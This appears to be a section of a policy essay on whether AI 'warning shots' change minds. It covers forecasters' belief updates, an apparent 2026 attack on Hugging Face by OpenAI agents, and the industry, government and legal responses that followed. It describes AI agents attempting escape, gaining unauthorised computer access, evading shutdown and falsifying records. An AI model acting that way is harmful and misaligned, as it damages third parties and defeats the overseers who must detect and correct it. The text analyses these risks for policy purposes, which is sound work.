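Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to the warnings. If each escape attempt is only slightly more competent than the last, none will seem like news until one works. Developers also have a reason to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves.

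A clear disaster might lead to the wrong response. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies argue that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. The RAND exercise gives this some support, since players in every run wanted more AI for defence after a fictional AI attack. They may have been right, if a narrow defensive system could help without creating the same danger. But it would be hard to stop people from using defence as an excuse for a general race to build more capable AI.

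Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main historical comparison. Experts had long warned that dangerous viruses might escape from laboratories, and researchers still disagree about whether this one did. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that a laboratory leak caused millions of deaths should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. When they wrote in August 2025, such research continued largely without restriction around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

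COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent, but an imperfect one because its origin is uncertain. Investigators might be able to prove an AI's role from its records, as they did in July, but in other cases they might not. An AI could then do a lot of harm without anyone treating it as a warning about AI. For example, an AI managing water treatment might make dangerous mistakes in five towns. One town might blame a faulty sensor, another might blame a contractor, and a third might suspect sabotage. By the time somebody compared the cases, each town would have its own explanation, repairs under way and perhaps a lawsuit.

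Even people who agree on the facts can draw opposite conclusions from a near miss. If nobody died, someone who already feared AI would conclude that a disaster had almost happened, while someone who didn't would conclude that the safeguards had worked.

Serious warnings may also come too late. An AI that can break out of a test and cause minor trouble for a website is probably still easy to stop, but few people will reorganise an industry because of it. An AI that can kill thousands of people while evading its developer would convince many more of them, but it might also be nearly impossible to stop. The harm an AI causes doesn't always reflect its capability, since a weak AI in charge of a chemical plant could kill many people by accident. But if people wait for undeniable evidence, they will generally have to stop a more capable AI.

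Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a small disaster could produce a strong response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, partly because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster in the same way. The Iraq example shows poor decision-making, but it suggests that people's response to a shock depends heavily on the plans they already have. Congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but a bill is still far from a working procedure.

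### How forecasters expected to change their minds

In spring 2023, a group of forecasters and AI experts estimated how much hypothetical disasters would change their views. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The two groups spent eight weeks reading and debating, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours.

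The two groups hardly persuaded each other. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The participants also estimated how likely such a catastrophe would be if certain events happened by 2030. One was a "warning shot", and another was a pair of warning shots in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. They spent about ten minutes on some forecasts and about an hour on others. The table shows each group's median.

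| Imagined event by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if it doesn't | Concerned group, if it happens | Concerned group, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning shot | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 0.10% | 32% | 22% |
| Escalating warning shots | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 0.10% | 37% | 23% |
| Escalating warning shots | 1 hour | 1.30% | 0.10% | 17% | 23% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1 hour | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 23% |

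The ten-minute forecasts suggest that the sceptics would barely change their minds even after two deadly disasters. But when they spent an hour on the question, their estimate rose thirteenfold, to 1.3%. That increase is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that low estimates limit how much people can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect a better than 10% chance of raising that estimate above 1%. But this limit doesn't fully explain why the sceptics chose a figure near 1% for the chance of a catastrophe if the escalating disasters happened. Their median estimate for the disasters was 0.25%. Someone who gave 0.25% to the disasters and 0.1% to a catastrophe could consistently raise the second figure to as much as 40% after the disasters. Many of the sceptics thought it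 would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone in a short time, and a disaster that killed thousands wouldn't refute that.

The concerned group's answers are harder to explain. Escalating disasters raised their estimate in the ten-minute forecast but lowered it in the longer one. Some of them may have expected survivors to take the danger seriously. With 11 people in the group, the difference could also be due to chance.

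More importantly, the study measured what people would believe about extinction or permanent collapse, not what they would be willing to do. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance, since both were far too high. A person who was certain that humanity would survive could still want to switch off an AI that had just killed 10,000 people. The small changes in the sceptics' beliefs are therefore poor evidence that they would oppose a shutdown.

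Among questions about events before 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% risk of extinction. The concerned group would lower its estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. The effect of a warning may therefore depend a good deal on who interprets it. A statement from an AI company's chief scientist might persuade engineers who would ignore an activist, but other people might suspect it was marketing.

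Rosenberg and colleagues later published a version of the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). All of these forecasts concern imagined events, and people are often bad at predicting how they will react. In 2026, people had a real incident to react to.

### After the July incident

The attack on Hugging Face came close to what people had meant by a warning shot. Nobody died, but it harmed a real company, and OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Booth it was "an important wake-up call". An anonymous OpenAI employee said related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time.

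On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and using the main model involved and the models derived from it. This was a real sacrifice for the company, and it shows that a developer can interrupt its own work after an alarm. But OpenAI acted six days after the decisive alarm, and the stop dealt with the existing agents without setting a rule for later ones. OpenAI's later 30-minute limit for checking an alarm does more to shorten a future response.

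A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for ways to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Theиr statement eventually had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

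The signatories didn't promise to slow down. They argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to do so alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to do it together. That is a reasonable account of the problem, but companies could start on some of those tools without waiting for a government, as John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a comment. The reason given in the statement is that AI may soon automate AI research. It doesn't mention Hugging Face, so it is uncertain how much that incident influenced the signatories.

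Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did make the connection. In September, he gave two reasons why companies must improve AI more slowly: the incident, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar motives could take over the whole internet by infecting its computers, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He rejected the idea that only OpenAI needed to learn from the incident, and noted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe ones.

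Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law might otherwise prevent such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

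Outside evaluators could help detect the danger sooner and settle more quickly whether an alarm is real, because they would already know the company's systems and have less reason to protect its reputation. They would help governments only if they could pass on what they saw, which METR couldn't fully do after its study of Anthropic. There may be good commercial or security reasons for such limits, but an emergency procedure would need a way around them.

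By then, people who agreed about the danger were divided over what to do. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, the companies should resume as slowly as they could without falling behind China. Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would last.

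International agreement also looked difficult. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported in September that China had called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". Chinese officials might suspect that American companies wanted to preserve their lead, and the companies had given them some reason to. The players in RAND's exercise had wanted a trusted channel to China for this sort of situation, because trust is hard to build after an emergency begins.

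The American government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls would follow by the end of January. These deadlines are more concrete than anything in the staff letter. Their effect will depend on whether auditors look for problems continuously or inspect paperwork once a year, and on whether anyone can make a company act on their findings.

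### What companies have to report

Governments can't respond to incidents they don't know about. Booth reports that laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. He says OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told him that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

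Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the higher threshold in the version the governor signed.

One argument for a high threshold is that if companies had to report every odd action by an agent, officials would receive thousands of trivial reports and might miss the important ones, as in the example of the 109 alarms. Another is that companies might look less carefully for problems they would have to disclose. But a warning shot is useful because people survive it, and a threshold based on mass casualties will exclude many of the incidents that people could learn from before a disaster.

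A reporting threshold based on behaviour would probably work better than one based on damage. For example, a law could require a short, confidential report within three days whenever an agent gained unauthorised access to someone else's computer. The Medicare breach would have qualified as soon as OpenAI found it, 29 days before the company told the Australian government. The Institute for Security and Technology's list could supply other triggers, such as an agent falsifying its records, although the broader ones would need tighter definitions.

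### How much was action

The timing test gives a way to separate measures that would speed up a future response from statements about the need for one.

| Response in 2026 | What someone has to do | What it could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop to training and use of the models involved | Stop work on those models | Containment of that incident only |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Pause an agent unless staff can explain the alarm | The decision |
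| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing | Nothing directly, though it may build support for other measures |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Give outsiders access similar to an employee's | Detection and checking |
| The White House accord | Create safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December | Detection, if the auditors work continuously |
| The California and New York laws | Report only very serious incidents, by Booth's account | Very little for a survivable warning |

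The response has been stronger than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw after earlier warnings. Within ten weeks of an incident in which nobody died, over a thousand insiders had signed a letter, the head of a leading company had called for a slowdown, and an agreement had been reached at the White House. People were also reacting to faster AI progress and to public warnings from researchers who had resigned, but a shock didn't have to be deadly to get the attention of people in power.

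The practical changes were narrower. Most of them improve what happens inside AI companies, which is where most of OpenAI's delay in July occurred. They would help much less with the problems facing officials in RAND's exercise, who didn't know which systems to isolate or how to coordinate with China. The two companies' own measures also depend on the companies continuing to follow them when a pause would be expensive.

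The response was also slow compared with the pace of AI progress. The auditor deadline of 31 December is 163 days after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will nearly triple in that period, so the auditors will start work on systems considerably more capable than the ones that prompted the agreement. The earliest date in Amodei's forecast of an internet-wide attack is March 2027, about two months after the minimum standards are due.
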